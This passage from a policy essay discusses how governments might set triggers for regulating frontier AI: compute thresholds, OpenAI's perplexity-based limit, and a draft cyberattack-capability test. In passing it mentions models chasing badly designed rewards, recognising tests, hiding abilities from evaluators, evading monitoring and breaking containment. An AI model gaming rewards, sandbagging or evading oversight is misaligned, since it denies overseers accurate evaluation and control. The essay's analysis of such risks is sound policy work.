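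Amodei defends the slower route by saying that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument applies the economists' point that waiting has value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. It explains why he did not want a pause in 2023 better than why he did not want mandatory testing in 2025, when tests would have taught governments a good deal. The more serious fault in the disclosure laws is that they set no condition for moving to the next stage, so each stage needed a new political fight.

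### If-then commitments

A trigger specifies that condition in advance. The idea came into AI policy mainly through if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would not release it until its safeguards reliably blocked such requests.

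Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of companies' commitments, concedes that they are often vague and thinly justified, but defends them in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He argues that risk assessment as thorough as the nuclear industry's could take decades to develop, so companies should treat a commitment like an early version of a product, releasing it, watching for faults and improving it. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the open questions it lists.

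This is sensible for a company, but a company that can improve its commitment can also weaken it. Putting the commitment into law prevents that but also makes improvement slower. Winter and Bullock suggest a compromise in which the legislature writes the conditional rule and an agency defines the technical terms, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can pass a bill. They accept that agencies are less accountable to voters, and would limit the powers legislators give them.

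Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for governments: AI that can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happened, officials would have to revise any plan that assumed slow progress.

Both are harder to apply than they look. If two working weeks are 80 hours, a system would need another 2.3 doublings from the roughly 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. At METR's doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, it would reach 80 hours at the end of November 2026, in March 2027 or in August 2027. But METR's tasks at the time could not measure reliably above 16 hours, so nobody could have used them to tell when a system had reached 80.

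Whether the research trigger has been met depends on what "substantially automated" means. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The company is well short of the 50% trigger if the term covers only work Claude led, but far past it if the term covers all work Claude took part in. Anthropic made these estimates itself, so a government would need outside evaluators to check them.

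Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that start a response automatically. AI systems have already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none prompted a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance and then argue about what it means. This is a good argument against an automatic ban, but a weaker one against an automatic review or a mild limit that is easy to lift. Without some automatic step, officials can argue about what a threshold means until the warning is useless.

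### Training compute as the measure

A good trigger measure changes before harm occurs, follows the risk closely, resists manipulation and can be checked by outsiders. Training compute does well on the first and last of these criteria. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that very large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, which regulators can track. For several years, the size of a run also roughly predicted what the model could do.

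Lawmakers used training compute widely for that reason. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Compute no longer follows capability closely, which makes it a weaker basis for a rule. Caputo was concerned with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a lot from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer when they answer, and they also get more capability from each operation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI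 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A rule with SB 1047's compute threshold would have missed most of those models.

If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third each year, a threshold that is right today would be ten times too high in about two years. Spending thresholds go out of date in the same way. Winter and Bullock note that SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have been out of date within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading reasoning system.

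Regulators can still use compute to decide which models must be tested, as long as the threshold is low and an agency can change it. If a model passes 10^25 FLOP and turns out to be harmless, its developer has only had to put it through a test. But compute is a poor basis for deciding which models to restrict.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the result of pretraining instead of its size. Testers run the model on text that was not in its training data and record the probability *p* that it assigns to each correct token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

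OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

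He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" in advance, for instance as having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The proposal is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Its measure reflects efficiency gains that a count of compute misses, because a developer that learns to train more efficiently gets a lower loss from the same number of operations.

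Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that it ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
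|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate loss once it became a target. They might stop improving pretraining and rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores when the rewards are badly designed. The limit would then push them towards a riskier method. Anthropic's models with larger pretraining runs showed slightly less misbehaviour in its automated tests, which gives this concern some support, but Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise such tests.

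Pachocki had already admitted several problems, including that companies use different data, which makes their losses hard to compare. He also says that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which affects what a limit means. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 9% of the remaining error if that minimum is zero, 27% if it is 0.5 and 44% if it is 0.6. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and have fallen quickly since. A regulator watching only loss would have missed most of the progress between those two models.

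Loss seems useful as an early warning that a company's next models will be stronger, but it doesn't work as a trigger for restrictions because it has no known connection to a particular harm. Kaplan would combine other measures, including capability scores measured after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI does.

### A sample trigger

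In the table's draft rule, compute and company size determine who takes the test, and a demonstrated ability determines who faces a restriction. The draft covers only cyberattacks, where the evidence is strongest. Anthropic proposed the company thresholds, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counting reinforcement learning, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
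| Measure | Successes in 30 attempts to take over a simulated, well-defended company network while a security team responds. A public institute runs the test before release, with the model's safeguards off, on a network the developer has never seen |
| Level | One success that human examiners have checked |
| Response | The developer may offer the model's hacking abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified, and may not publish the weights |
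| Expiry | The restriction ends after 12 months unless the institute publishes new results that justify renewal. The whole rule ends after three years unless the legislature renews it |
| Appeal | The developer may demand a second test on a different network. An independent panel decides within 30 days, and the restriction stays in place until then |

The number of attempts matters as much as the level. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, but only a 65% chance in 10. With 30 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would meet the trigger about a quarter of the time. Examiners have to check each success because the model might have exploited a fault in the simulation. OpenAI's two Astra models took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in every completed run in December 2026, but no security team was watching,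 so those results would not have met this level.

To answer Sacks's complaint about queues, the rule could give the institute 30 days to finish. If it missed the deadline, the developer could sell the model to verified customers but still not publish the weights. The restriction also stays in place during an appeal, because nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. If the institute has made a mistake, the developer loses a month of some sales.

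The expiry clauses follow Frazier, who complains that many state AI laws have no end date and few ways to find out whether they work. Because the institute can renew the restriction based on new evidence, the legislature doesn't have to vote on it every year.

The institute could use the Epoch Capabilities Index to decide when to start preparing. If officials need 18 months to write a rule, hire testers and build the network, they have to begin 21 points before the level at which they expect models to pass, assuming the index keeps rising by 14 points a year. If the rule and the network already exist and officials need only three months, they can begin 3.5 points before it. If the rate of progress doubled, the first plan would fall nine months short and the second about six weeks short. Drafting the response in advance therefore protects a government better than a slightly more accurate forecast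 would. Nobody knows exactly which index score corresponds to success on the network, so the institute should use the index only to decide when to start preparing.

The draft's main weakness is that it doesn't catch a model that hides its ability. The institute could vary how it describes the task and compare the results with the company's internal records, but a model that hides its ability well enough might still pass as harmless.

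### Measures worth taking either way

Some measures need no trigger because they help in most futures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, centre their policy on such measures in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They favour resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, over limiting powerful models to a few companies. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and make society depend on those companies never failing. They would put many defences where attacks arrive. An email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

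The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 fit their argument, since Britain's cyber security agency found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Even Anthropic, which wants a power to block models, devotes half of its framework to resilience. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Most of these measures would help against natural epidemics or human hackers even if AI stopped improving. Anthropic admits that it has much less to suggest for the other two of its four risks, loss of control and automated research.

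Winter and Bullock want to build the state's capacity to regulate before anyone knows what rules it will need. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody can predict how, that some government oversight will then be inevitable, and that competent institutions take years to create. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but gather information, protect whistleblowers, hire experts and learn to evaluate models. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. Reporting can take companies very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned that rule after Trump revoked Biden's order, which suggests that such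 capacity needs to be established by statute.

They also think governments should spend almost without limit on this, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition would justify the cost. Sarma and colleagues warn against this kind of open-ended reasoning about catastrophe, and the earlier arithmetic gives a more useful limit. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $100 billion loss, and that trained staff and working tests would let a late rule prevent 40% of the loss instead of 20%. That capacity would prevent an additional $20 billion of the loss, so at a 10% chance it is worth $2 billion. This is far more than most governments spend on evaluating AI, but it is specific enough for a finance ministry to dispute.

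Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same investments in capacity, but warn that many would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. That is a reason for governments to begin with what they can finish quickly, such as incident reports and access for outside testers, and not to rely on this design alone when a dangerous ability has already appeared in a test.

### What moved governments in 2026

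Here is where the main measures stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Similar duties to disclose |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in early 2026 | Similar duties to disclose |
| President Trump's executive order on frontier AI | In place by June 2026 | A larger federal role, but no mandatory testing |
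| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Agreed in autumn 2026 | Companies work on common safety standards |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the largest models assess and reduce systemic risks, or face fines |
| Amodei's five principles and the Casar–Sanders ban | Proposals | None yet |

Most of the American activity followed a demonstration or an incident. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and by June Amodei was describing policymakers as more open to action and praising Trump's order as an incremental step. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wanted the order to make testing compulsory. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Mythos Preview helped prompt the order. In June the administration also temporarily restricted foreign access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5. According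 to Kahn, the restriction led the British government to study what losing access to American AI would cost.

An incident can make people want to act without showing which model they should act on. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acted before any legislature did. It paused parts of its training for two weeks, monitored its models more closely and made it harder for them to reach the internet. The incidents influenced Congress more than any graph. The Tribune quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who cited several cases of OpenAI's models breaking containment and said that GPT-6 Astra should be withdrawn if the company could not guarantee its safety. But OpenAI had said that Astra played no part in the July attack.

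Governments were less receptive at first to Amodei's appeal to an accelerating trend. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea of slowing down and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei notes that the later White House accord supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators. However, the accord is an agreement with companies, which can abandon it more easily than they could escape a statute.

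The EU's enforcement powers took effect in 2026 on a date that legislators had written into the AI Act two years earlier, along with the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No trend or event that year triggered them. No government has come closer to fixing a trigger in advance, and it worked in that the powers began on schedule without another political fight. The Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are high enough, and requires the Commission to keep the criteria up to date. Those provisions matter more now that developers can build stronger models without larger training runs.
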